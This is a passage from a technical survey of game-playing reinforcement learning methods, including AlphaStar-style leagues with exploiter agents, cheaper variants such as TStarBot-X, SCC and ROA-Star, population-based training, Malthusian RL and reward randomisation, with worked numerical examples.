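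The human matches suggest that weaknesses remained. Huang and colleagues studied the published recordings and found that strong players easily beat AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons near the opponent's base early in the game and uses them to attack. They attribute these losses to AlphaStar rarely scouting, which leaves it without information about what the opponent is doing. Vinyals and colleagues had included a cannon rush among their held-out test strategies, but rising scores against a trained agent's version of a strategy evidently did not guarantee a good defence against a skilled person's version.

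If exploiters fail to beat the main agent, a developer should train one of them for much longer, or from a different starting point, before concluding that the agent is robust.

### The effect of resets remains unmeasured

Vinyals and colleagues added exploiters and resets together, so none of the three leagues in the comparison had exploiters without resets. The 284-point gain is evidence for the combination, and the resets may have contributed most of it or very little.

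The resets are even harder to judge because these runs were short. Each lasted 10 billion steps, about a nineteenth of a main agent's training in the full league. If the time limits were the same, a main exploiter that never reached the 70% threshold would have reset only twice, and a league exploiter about once on average. Such a short test could not have shown most of what repeated resets might contribute, such as a succession of different attacks over several weeks.

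The full league may also have received more training in this comparison. A one-race league with all three roles has four learners, compared with one in a league of main agents only. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each learner, the full league used about four times as much computation. A main agent trained alone for four times as many steps might have closed some of the gap.

The unit plots do not isolate the effect of resets either. Exploiters differ from main agents in their resets, their opponents and their training without z, and any of these differences could make them change units more often.

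A direct test would train several leagues with the same number of learners and steps, varying only what happens to an exploiter after its snapshot is saved. The exploiter could continue training, reset to the supervised agent, or copy the current main agent. The runs would have to be long enough for many resets. Training new attackers against each final main agent would then show which league left the fewest weaknesses.

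#### How much came from human data

In the simplified set-up, human data added 1,391 Elo points in all, much more than exploiters did. The KL penalty alone accounted for 380 of those points, which exceeded the gain from both types of exploiter combined.

These gains are not strictly comparable, because Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data using only main agents. They did not test whether exploiters could make up for missing human data. DeepMind thinks exploiters could not, because even a diverse league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. The agent trained without human data performed poorly, which is consistent with this view, but it had no exploiters to train against.

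Another of their tests suggests that an agent can easily neglect new strategies. To keep the contest fair, AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Without this limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392, even though it could act faster. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have spent more of its training refining its control of individual units and less learning varied strategies. If so, the limit also helped the agent explore.

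During training, AlphaStar's value estimate could use the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own. The agent won 82% of games against a fixed set of opponents with this information and 22% without it, a difference that had little to do with exploration or training opponents. A developer who copied the league but left out this information could get poor results and wrongly blame the exploiters.

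### Results against people, and their cost

DeepMind tested the three main agents on Battle.net, where the service chose the opponents and maps. The agents played without a prescribed z:

| Race | Supervised agent's rating | Final agent's rating | Final agent's wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 |

All three main agents reached Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven divisions. After 27 days of league training, they were already in the top 0.5% of about 90,000 active players on the European server, and the remaining 17 days moved them into the top 0.15% on average. These results show that the whole procedure worked, but they are little evidence of how much any single part contributed. The three main agents trained in the same league and played one another throughout, although Vinyals and colleagues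 count the three races as independent repetitions.

The tests also made it difficult for a player to lose to AlphaStar, study the recording and return with a plan to exploit it. DeepMind spread the games of the final test over several accounts to keep AlphaStar anonymous. In the earlier test, after 27 days of training, DeepMind stopped the matches after 50 games because the anonymity had failed. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

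Huang and colleagues later allowed this kind of preparation against their own agent. Three professionals each played it 20 times and could study recordings between games. The agent led all of them at first, but its win rate fell as they tried more strategies, and it finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins. AlphaStar never faced such a test, so its ranking does not measure how well the exploiters had prepared it for an opponent who keeps looking for weaknesses.

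Each of the league's 12 learners trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for a total of 384 TPUs. Each learner ran 16,000 games at once on roughly 4,200 ordinary processor cores, so the whole league had 192,000 games in progress at any time. Over the full run, each main agent trained for about 190 billion steps.

Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so three quarters of this computing power went to agents that DeepMind did not intend to keep. Few other groups had that much computing power. Han et al. and Huang et al. both set out to train a league with far less.

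## Running a league on a smaller budget

An exploiter that returns to the supervised agent needs enough training to catch up with the main agent before its time runs out. On slower hardware it may never do so. AlphaStar's main exploiters could complete their limit of 4 billion steps in about a day. The StarCraft II agent in *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) learned at about 800 steps per second. At that speed, 4 billion steps would take 58 days, as long as SCC's whole training run.

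### TStarBot-X: exploiters that inherit

For TStarBot-X, Han and colleagues first tried a plain copy of AlphaStar's league. They trained only Zerg players on one map, with 144 GPUs and 13,440 processor cores. Their league consumed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate and generated it at about 1/73. The gap in generation is wider because TStarBot-X trained on each step about five times and AlphaStar only twice.

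The plain league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. With AlphaStar's step limits, one exploiter period took more than 10 days, so the league gained very few opponents. With shorter limits, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and catching up became harder as the main agent improved. In several repetitions, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks.

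TStarBot-X also started from a weaker supervised agent. AlphaStar's supervised agent played at Diamond level, the division above Platinum, while TStarBot-X's sometimes lost to Platinum players. Han and colleagues attribute the gap to a much smaller network (20 million parameters against 139 million) and human data from Zerg games only.

They designed three new kinds of exploiter:

| Exploiter | First starting point | Where it starts its next period |
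|---|---|---|
| Specific | A supervised agent tuned on human games with one unit or strategy | The same tuned agent |
| Evolutionary | A supervised agent | The saved evolutionary exploiter that does best against the main agent |
| Adaptive evolutionary | A supervised agent | A saved exploiter that wins 20–50% of games against the main agent, or the supervised agent if there is none |

If several saved copies qualify for the adaptive rule, the exploiter continues from the one with a win rate closest to 50%. For example, if three copies win 65%, 48% and 40% of their games, the exploiter continues from the 48% copy, because the main agent can already learn from the 65% one. If the main agent later cuts the 65% copy's win rate to 45%, that copy also qualifies, unless an exploiter has already continued from it. When the periods of the purely evolutionary kind were too short, it added several strong,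 similar exploiters in quick succession, and the main agent's value estimates changed sharply.

The final 57-day run had one main agent with 32 training GPUs and eight exploiters with 8 each. All eight exploiters used the adaptive rule, and six began from supervised agents tuned on different strategies. Each period lasted between 76.5 and 153 million steps, or roughly 12 to 25 hours.

Han and colleagues also changed how the main agent learned. Six hand-written rules encouraged obvious responses, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft. For the last 15 days, a second KL penalty kept the main agent's opening play close to that of a copy saved about 12 hours earlier. Unlike the supervised agent, this copy improves as training goes on.

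In week-long comparisons on the same hardware, the new exploiters made the league as a whole only slightly stronger than the plain league. The main agents improved more clearly, and the exploiters used a wider range of units. The rules helped a little, and the second KL penalty brought a large improvement, so much of the measured gain came from changing the main agent's training. But a week may be too short to judge the adaptive rule, because early in training the exploiters easily passed 50% and so went back to their supervised agents, much as AlphaStar's do.

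The final agents won 35 of 36 games against two Master and two Grandmaster players. Both Master players specialised in other races, so their 24 losses are less informative.

### SCC: exploiters that branch off the main agent

Wang and colleagues also found that exploiters took longer to train from the supervised agent as the league grew stronger. They started new exploiters from the current main agent instead, and rewarded them for following a particular human strategy, z, as well as for winning. They call this agent branching.

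The main agent could already partly follow many of these strategies. When it did so against a copy of itself with no prescribed strategy, it won between 35% and 65% of games, depending on z. An exploiter that starts from the main agent with a good z is therefore roughly evenly matched with it at first, while a supervised agent would lose almost every game.

The extra reward also led exploiters to develop attacks that they seldom learned from wins and losses alone, such as the reaper rush, an early raid with fast infantry. After training against exploiters that specialised in this rush, the main agent defended well against human players who used it.

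Because its exploiters needed less compute, SCC could train three main agents. Two started from the supervised agent at different times, and the third branched off the first. The second joined about 15 days after the first and caught up with it in about another 15. SCC then beat two professional players 2–0 each. However, it had no strict cap on its speed of action, and Huang and colleagues say it acted much faster than people do. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between leagues with and without branching, so the evidence for branching is mainly their own experience.

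### ROA-Star: exploiters with set goals

Huang and colleagues combined both starting points in ROA-Star. Their league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. At each reset, an exploiter took one of three forms:

- With probability 30%, it copied the current main agent and practised a strategy with which the main agent often won. The aim was to find weaknesses in the control of individual units.
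- With probability 50%, it returned to the supervised agent and practised a strategy that the main agent executed badly.
- With probability 20%, it returned to the supervised agent with no set strategy, as in AlphaStar.

An exploiter kept its strategy until the next reset, so all of its training went into one plan. Huang and colleagues replaced AlphaStar's build-order reward with a reward for each correct item up to the first mistake. They also added a training term that raised the probability of the item the agent should have built. With AlphaStar's reward, no exploiter had completed any of the six unusual build orders. With these changes, agents that had built all the earlier items in those orders built the last one 50% to 80% of the time.

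ROA-Star also used a separate network, trained on human games, to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what the agent had seen. The agent received a reward when its scouting made these predictions more accurate. Against an opponent trained on one particular plan with Stalkers, a ranged ground unit, this raised the win rate from 22% to 52%.

Huang and colleagues compared five leagues after five days on equal hardware. The test was each main agent's lowest win rate against main agents from all the leagues:

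| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| With random goals for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent modelling | 19% |
| With chosen goals for exploiters | 21% |
| With chosen goals and opponent modelling | 50% |

Choosing the goals worked better than drawing them at random, and the two improvements together helped far more than either alone. After 10 days, ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent from its own league or the AlphaStar copy was 44%, while the copy's lowest was 1%, though these tests only used agents from the same project. Besides playing its 20-game series against three professionals, ROA-Star won one of two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then ranked second in the world among Protoss players.

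Huang and colleagues describe ROA-Star's resources as orders of magnitude below AlphaStar's. ROA-Star's four learners together processed about 44,000 steps per second, while AlphaStar's twelve processed about 600,000, or about 14 times as many. Per learner, the difference was less than a factor of 5. ROA-Star is a small league only by AlphaStar's standards, since it used 256 GPUs for 50 days to train one race on one map.

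### A denser reward for the exploiter

An exploiter that receives a reward only at the end of a game learns slowly, particularly while it loses nearly every game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it feedback at every step. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter, and the frozen main agent already has estimates of how good its positions are. The exploiter's reward becomes

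r = R − αγ · max Q(s′, a)

where R is the game's own reward, Q is the main agent's estimate of what each of its actions a will earn in the next state s′, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and α sets the weight of the extra term. With α = 0.01, if the main agent values its best action at 6, the exploiter loses about 0.06. If the value is −6, it gains 0.06. To stop the exploiter from prolonging a game to collect such gains, Bairamian and colleagues shift the extra term so that it never rises above zero.

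The method was tested in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game, using one machine to run the game and two GPUs. The league had one main agent and one exploiter. The exploiter counted as successful once it won 85% of its duels, and it then restarted from random weights. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new reward produced 11 successful exploiters. Two hand-made rewards, for landing hits and for avoiding them, produced at most 9. Progress slowed in longer training, even with the new reward's denser feedback. In a run of more than 100 hours, the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters and the plain win–loss reward produced 13.

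The best main agent trained with the new exploiter won 80% of duels against the best one trained with plain exploiters, and at least 66% against those trained with hand-made rewards. But in Atari Boxing, a simpler game, a reward for each landed punch worked better.

The main agent's estimates can also mislead the exploiter, especially about weaknesses that the estimates don't reflect. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win until shortly before it lost a ring of stones. A reward based on that estimate would have penalised the attacker during most of a successful attack. A small α reduces this problem, and at least one exploiter should probably train on wins and losses alone.

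### Starting games partway through

A league can also save computation by starting some games in positions from which the agents still have much to learn. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, explain the benefit with a repeated game of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row, and the game ends at the first round it fails to win. With random play, it wins ten rounds in a row about once in 59,000 games. If training begins at the last round and works backwards, each round needs only a modest number of games, and the total grows in proportion to n instead of 3ⁿ.

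Their method stores positions that the agents have visited and gives each one the weight

w(s) = α · (average change in value)² + variance

The change is how far the value estimates have moved since the previous checkpoint. The variance measures how much the two players' estimates differ after reversing the sign of one. If the estimates move from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2, the average change is 0.2, the variance is 0.04, and the weight with α = 1 is 0.08. A position whose estimates agree and no longer change gets a weight of zero. Games start from a stored position 70% of the time and from the normal opening otherwise, which preserves any convergence guarantee the underlying algorithm has.

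In a hide-and-seek game, where hiders build shelters and seekers learn to climb over them with ramps, this method reached the known equilibrium with half as many samples as self-play. In three football exercises, its exploitability, estimated using trained opponents, was 0.35, 0.60 and 0.45, compared with 0.48, 0.68 and 0.83 for self-play. Only the last difference is large compared with the variation between the three runs.

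The method requires a game that allows training to start from a saved position. Chen and colleagues did not test it inside a league, although it works with any choice of opponents. It would neglect positions where both networks make the same error, so it cannot replace exploiters.

### Setting up a small league

Before choosing a time limit, a developer should measure how many steps an exploiter needs to beat the current main agent from each starting point. Suppose the hardware processes 10,000 steps per second, slightly fewer than one ROA-Star learner, for 30 days. The developer reserves the last three days for training new attackers against the finished agent. For the first 27 days, the main agent gets 4,000 steps per second and the exploiters share 6,000. In a trial, an exploiter that starts from the supervised agent needs 300 million steps to beat the main agent.

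| Number of exploiters | Time per attempt | Main agent's training meanwhile | Attempts in 27 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 hours | 400 million steps | About 47 |
| 6 | 83 hours | 1.2 billion steps | About 47 |

Six exploiters make the same total number of attempts as two, but the main agent trains three times as long during each attempt, which makes it harder for an exploiter to catch up. Two is the better choice here unless the developer wants to cover several known strategies at once, as Han and colleagues did.

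AlphaStar's limit of 4 billion steps would let one failed attempt run for 15 days. A limit of 600 million steps, twice the measured need, would stop it after 56 hours.

**Reset point.** The supervised agent is a good default as long as exploiters that start from it can still learn to beat the main agent, because it has none of the main agent's habits. The developer should test this again as the main agent improves. Once exploiters regularly reach their time limit without winning, some of them should start from a saved exploiter or from a copy of the main agent with a set strategy. In a game simple enough to learn within hours, exploiters may be able to start from random weights.

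**Reset trigger.** A 70% win rate is a common trigger for resetting an exploiter, but measuring it reliably takes enough games. An exploiter with a true win rate of 62% will win 70 or more games in about 6% of 100-game tests, so frequent checks are likely to trigger a reset too early.

### Later evidence on small leagues

Later results support training against learned exploiters but also show that a league does not guarantee a robust agent. In *FightLadder* (2024), a fighting-game benchmark, a league used about 14 times as many steps as independent PPO learners and earned a much higher Elo rating. A newly trained exploiter still beat the league's best agent 94% of the time. *Learning to Contest* (2026) compared a growing pool of learned exploiters with a single fixed adversary in a resource-sharing game. On a scale where 6 means no protection, exploitability was 1.20 to 1.51 with the pool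 and 1.90 to 2.24 with the fixed adversary.

Several recent projects save computation by simplifying the league. For the card game Coup, *Strategy Masking* (2025) trains a new exploiter from random weights each time it saves a copy of the main agent. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains no exploiters alongside its main agent, which races its own earlier versions 75% of the time and 20 fixed policies otherwise. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against older versions of itself, deliberately flawed players, and a pool of fixed size. A new version of the agent replaces the pool's lowest-rated member if the new version has a higher rating.

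Training against fixed opponents takes little compute, but it may prepare an agent poorly for playing other trained agents. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) compared five training recipes in the card game Exploding Kittens. The recipe that kept fixed outside opponents in training did best against a random player, a rule-based program and two language models, but its agents finished 17.7th on average in a playoff among 20 trained agents.

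Small budgets also make it hard to tell which settings matter. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a project on competitive Pokémon battles, measured each variant over 256 to 512 games, which left an uncertainty of 4 to 6 percentage points. Almost every individual change it tried had an effect within that uncertainty. Reliably detecting a 3-point difference between two agents with win rates near 50% would take over 4,000 games for each. The result would still apply only to those two agents, and a developer would have to repeat the training runs to find out whether the setting caused the difference.

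## Populations that copy, perturb and resize their members

Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents at once and uses their results to adjust settings during training, rather than comparing settings in separate runs. It replaces weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. PBT searches over settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the network's weights) and over reward weights, such as how much an agent earns for picking up a flag.

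PBT overwrites weak agents without saving them, whereas a league keeps frozen players as opponents. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a PBT population could lose its last scissors player just because paper was rare at the time. Developers can combine the two by using PBT to tune a league's learners.

### One replacement, step by step

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a loop that every agent runs:

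1. Train for a while with the current settings.
2. Measure recent performance, for example the average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. After enough training since the last change (1 to 10 million steps in their reinforcement learning tests), compare the result with the rest of the population.
4. If the agent is in the bottom 20%, copy the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
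5. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and go back to training.

Suppose a population has ten agents. The ninth-ranked agent averages a reward of 34, and the top two average 80 and 76. The ninth happens to draw the second-best agent, which has a learning rate of 0.0004 and an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out) of 0.01. It copies that agent, then multiplies the learning rate by 1.2 and the entropy bonus by 0.8, giving 0.00048 and 0.008. It now plays exactly like the agent it copied but will learn differently. If the new settings are worse, it will probably fall in the ranking and copy again.

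Because settings change during training, PBT can find a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls over time. It takes about as long as a single run if there is enough hardware to train every agent at once. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with random search, in which the same number of agents keep random settings and never copy one another. On 15 tasks in a 3D environment, PBT raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four of those tasks, the average score was 68 with full PBT, 58 with random search, 55 when agents copied only weights and 43 when they copied only settings.

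Small populations gained little from PBT. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, ten agents scored 5,509 with PBT and 5,635 without it, while 80 agents scored 9,001 with it and 6,506 without. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind applied PBT to Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018). Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can tag an opponent to send them back to the opponent's base. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and the map changed every game.

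The population had 30 agents, which served as one another's teammates and opponents. For each game, the program picked one agent at random and then three others of similar skill. If the first agent would beat another with probability x, according to their Elo ratings, the other's weight was proportional to

e^(−18(x − 0.5)²)

An evenly matched agent was therefore about 18 times as likely to join as one that the first agent would beat 90% of the time. Under AlphaStar's x(1 − x) weighting, it would be less than three times as likely.

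Agents that trained only on the win or loss after five minutes learned nothing because the signal was too rare. Each agent therefore had its own internal reward for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or seeing an opponent capture one. Reinforcement learning maximised the internal reward, while PBT selected agents by how often they won. An agent could inherit a useful reward scheme along with a useful policy. The evolved rewards put a large weight on picking up the flag early on, but that weight later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled.

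From time to time, each agent compared itself with another random agent. It probably copied the rival if the rival's team would beat its own in at least 70% of games, which takes a rating gap of about 74 points per player. The paper gives 70% as the threshold, but under a literal reading of its wording, an agent would copy even a rival that it beats 60% of the time. After copying, each inherited value had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent then trained for at least 1,000 games before the next change.

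#### Comparison with self-play

A learning curve from DeepMind (2019) shows the population passing average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards levelled off below strong human players. In a simpler test, two teammates collected flags on new maps without opponents, which shows what each part of the method added:

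| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with standard points | 9 |
| Population with standard points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two time scales | 37 |

The step from 9 to 14 combines two changes, because the population provided varied teammates and opponents as well as tuned settings. The largest step came from the network's design, which doesn't depend on using a population. The test also measures navigation and teamwork, so the relative importance of the parts may differ when opponents fight back.

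#### Results against people

In a *Capture the Flag* tournament that DeepMind ran with 40 people, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Quick reactions explain some of this advantage. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. But strong players still won only 21% of the time against agents trained with a delay of about a quarter of a second.

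Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses in the agents' play. After six hours of practice on one complex map that the agents had never trained on, the testers won consistently by learning which routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games. Training a population of 30 agents had therefore left a weakness, although exploiting it required a fixed map. No agent in this population was trained specifically to find such weaknesses, as AlphaStar's exploiters are.

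### How copying reduces variety

In PBT, the number of initial agents with descendants in the population can fall but never rise. In family trees from two of their experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues found that every final agent descended from the same initial agent, although other lines had survived for a long time.

All the agents in a population would eventually descend from one original agent even if none were better than another. Suppose 32 agents are ranked purely by chance, and in each round the bottom eight each copy a random member of the top eight. On average, this would take roughly 85 rounds. Real differences in skill usually make it faster.

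In a multi-agent game, the population also supplies the opponents and teammates. If one agent's descendants take over, training can become much like self-play and lose most of the variety the population was meant to provide. Jaderberg and colleagues list difficulty in maintaining diversity as a limitation of their Capture the Flag system.

#### Greedy selection

PBT also favours changes that improve results soonest. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can drive the learning rate too low. Lowering the rate often improves results at once, because the agent makes fewer disruptive changes. Agents with low rates then replace those with high rates, and soon no agent in the population can change its policy enough to find a better strategy.

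They trained 32 agents to move simulated bodies, with a round of copying every million steps. After a billion steps, the best agents scored:

| Task | Random search | PBT | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On four of the five tasks, PBT did worse than agents that never copied. It led on Walker2D after 50 million steps, scoring 3,822 to their 3,309, but hardly improved after that. When Doulazmi and colleagues held all settings fixed so that agents copied only weights, PBT still fell behind on some tasks, so copying weights can itself hurt performance. It helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however. These are single-agent tasks, and the effect may differ when agents are also one another's opponents.

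#### Ways to keep more variety

The simplest remedy is to copy less often. Doulazmi and colleagues found that copying every 10 to 50 million steps mostly beat random search, but the best interval depended on the task. The share of agents replaced may matter less. In *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023), replacing 25% worked only slightly better than replacing 10% or 50%. Another remedy is to copy only when the gap in performance is clear, as Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) do in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. Their eight learners outperformed eight independent runs with the same compute.

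Another remedy is to keep lineages apart. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) selects one sub-population for immediate performance and the others for how quickly they improve. Doulazmi and colleagues use four groups of eight agents, each with its own copying interval of 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. If an agent in a slow group beats one in a fast group, the fast group can copy its weights and settings. When the fast group's agent is better, the slow group copies only the weights, so that it doesn't inherit a learning rate that has fallen too far.

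*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) uses a population of only eight agents and restarts it whenever progress stalls. Each restart doubles the interval between rounds. Half of the agents get new random weights, and the rest get good weights that have been shrunk and had noise added. Across eight tasks, the method clearly beat five earlier versions of PBT whose intervals had not been tuned. With tuned intervals, one of the five scored slightly higher but needed four times as much compute.

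In *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), versions of PBT that use a statistical model to pick new settings tended to be greedier than those that change them at random. The added greediness helped on tasks where quick gains lead to good final results and hurt on others.

A developer can also reward variety directly. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes each policy by its actions in a chosen set of states. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the resulting objective as

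(1 − λ) Σ J(πᵢ) + λ det(K)

where J is a policy's expected reward, K is a table of similarities between policies, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the importance of variety. For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². It is 0.96 if k is 0.2, 0.19 if k is 0.9, and zero if the policies are identical. In a larger population, a single pair of identical policies makes it zero, however different the others are. This fits badly with PBT, which creates such a pair every time an agent copies another.

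None of these remedies guarantees that any agent discovers the better strategy. In Tang and colleagues' Agar.io experiments, for instance, PBT did not find cooperation.

### Malthusian reinforcement learning

Changes in a population's size can also push its members to explore. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when people become better off, their numbers grow until the gains are gone. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2019) turns this idea into a training method.

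An island is one copy of the game, with a variable number of players. A species is a set of individuals that share one policy network and spread over many islands. After each episode, the network learns from the experience of all its individuals, and the species' individuals shift towards the islands where the species earned more reward.

For a given species, let μᵢ be the probability that an individual goes to island i. These probabilities are proportional to e^(wᵢ), where each wᵢ is an adjustable weight. If φᵢ is the species' average reward on island i, the update works out to

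wᵢ ← wᵢ + α μᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), with fᵢ = φᵢ − η log μᵢ

Here f̄ is the μ-weighted average of f over the islands, and α is the speed of adaptation. The term with η favours islands with few individuals, so some of the species stays even on islands where it does badly.

Suppose a species of 960 is split evenly between two islands, where it earns averages of 120 and 80. With α = 0.01, the weights change by +0.1 and −0.1. The first island's share rises from 50% to 55%, so it gets about 528 individuals in the next episode instead of 480. The total stays at 960, which keeps the amount of computation fixed.

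#### Clamity

Leibo and colleagues tested exploration with a game called Clamity. Each player is a young clam that can swim around a map of 36 by 60 squares but sees only the 15 by 15 squares around it. At any time it can settle permanently, after which it grows a shell and filters food from the water for the rest of the 250 steps. Rich nutrient patches lie out of sight, more than ten steps from the start.

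For a clam on its own, settling at once is a local optimum. If a settled clam earns 1 point per step, one that settles on step 1 earns 249 points and one that swims for ten more steps earns 239. Each step of swimming loses a point unless the clam reaches a patch, so policy gradient updates make the agent settle earlier and earlier. Soon it never swims far enough to find a patch.

Crowding reverses this incentive. All the clams start close together, and a clam whose shell touches another's gets no food. A clam that settles immediately in a crowd may earn nothing, while one that swims ten steps into open water still earns 239. As a species does better on an island, more of its members arrive there and the open water fills up too, so the clams spread further out until some reach the patches. No agent has to try an action that looks bad, so this is another case of exploration by exploitation.

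To check that the species had learned something useful to a clam on its own, Leibo and colleagues tested single individuals on an empty island:

| Training | Result when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Alone | Always settled at once |
| Alone, with a curiosity reward | Found the patches occasionally, mostly early in training |
| In a fixed group of 32 | Found the patches less consistently, then went back to settling at once |
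| In groups of changing size | Found the patches and kept using them |

The curiosity reward is a form of intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent generates for itself. The agent received it for reaching observations it could not predict. It helped little here because a clam can swim through open water for several steps without seeing anything change.

The fixed group shows that crowding produced much of the effect, even without changes in size. Its size was also favourable, since most of the changing populations had settled near 32 on their best islands. A developer who had to guess might have picked a group too small to push any players outwards. Clamity was designed to have this trap and this way out, so the result is weak evidence about games where extra players do not lower one another's rewards.

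In a second game, players earned more by specialising in one of two kinds of plant, and each kind grew better when others ate the competing kind. Four species of 240 individuals earned more than one species of 960, both per individual and in total. With separate networks, each species could learn one role, whereas a single network had to contain both roles and select between them.

### Choosing a design and paying for it

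| Design | What trains in parallel | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 8 to 80 complete learners | Good settings or reward weights are unknown, or change during training |
| Population play, as in Capture the Flag | 30 learners, with 1,920 games running at once | Agents must work with unfamiliar teammates |
| Malthusian training | One or a few networks, with 960 individuals | The number of players can vary, and crowding lowers rewards |
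| League | 12 learners in AlphaStar, plus frozen players that need no training | Opponents can exploit forgotten or untested strategies |

The computation PBT needs grows almost in proportion to the population. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019), 20 agents took roughly three times as much computation as five. In Capture the Flag, each of the 30 agents trained for about 450,000 games, or more than four years of playing time. Malthusian training needs few networks, but the simulator still has to run every individual.

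A developer who can train only a handful of learners should probably not begin with standard PBT, which had weak results with ten agents. With a larger population, it helps to record which original agent each member descends from. If one line takes over while results stay flat, the developer can copy less often or add agents with new random weights. The fair baseline for the finished population is the same number of independent runs, since those also give the developer many chances to get lucky.

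## Restarting training to reach a different equilibrium

A random restart helps only if the new run starts in the basin of attraction of a better equilibrium. If each run does so with probability p, then N runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one success, a developer needs

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. In the stag hunt that Tang and colleagues analyse, p is at most 16% when a lone stag hunter loses 10 points, and at most 1.95% when the loss is 100. Even at those limits, it takes 18 runs with the smaller loss and 153 with the larger one. With the lower chances calculated earlier for small simultaneous steps, 1 in 72 and about 1 in 5,200, the numbers rise to 215 and about 15,600.

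Restarting training usually leads to the same equilibrium because every run samples its initial policy from the same distribution. A new seed changes every weight in the network, but an untrained policy still usually chooses each action with roughly equal probability. That starting point is well inside the basin of attraction of the Hare equilibrium, so even 215 runs may be too few to reach a different one.

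Getting the same result from several runs is also weak evidence that nothing better exists. If each run has a 1 in 72 chance of finding a better result, there is a 76% chance that 20 runs all miss it. With 95% confidence, 20 matching runs rule out only other results that more than about 14% of runs would reach.

### Training on altered rewards

Tang and colleagues' alternative, reward randomisation, changes the game instead of the starting policy. It trains a separate pair of agents on each of several randomly altered reward schemes, tests every pair in the original game, and keeps the best pair.

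Suppose the altered payoffs in the stag hunt are 0.5 for hunting the stag together, 0.3 for hunting it alone, −0.2 for taking the hare alone and −0.4 for both taking hares. Hunting the stag now earns more whatever the partner does, so the agents learn to do it from any starting point. When they return to the original game, both hunt the stag and earn 4 each, and neither gains by switching alone.

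Tang and colleagues prove that this works often enough to be useful. If all four payoffs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, each run ends at Stag with a probability of at least 40%, so N runs find it with a probability of at least

1 − 0.6^N

Each training run uses randomly drawn payoffs and has a 40% chance of reaching the equilibrium in which both players choose Stag, so six independent runs have a 95.3% chance of reaching it at least once. In a quarter of the draws, Stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. The other 15 percentage points come from games in which the outcome depends on the starting policies. Training doesn't use the original payoffs, so these probabilities stay the same however much a lone stag hunter loses in the original game.

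Agents trained with altered rewards need to be tested in the original game, because they can also learn behaviour that scores very badly there. In a ten-round stag hunt where an agent hunting the stag alone lost 50 points per round, a pair trained in the ordinary way always hunted hares and scored 20 points in total. A pair trained with a reward only for hunting the stag together scored 74.8 out of a possible 80. Under another reward scheme, one agent learned to hunt the stag alone every round, and the pair scored −470.

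#### Longer games

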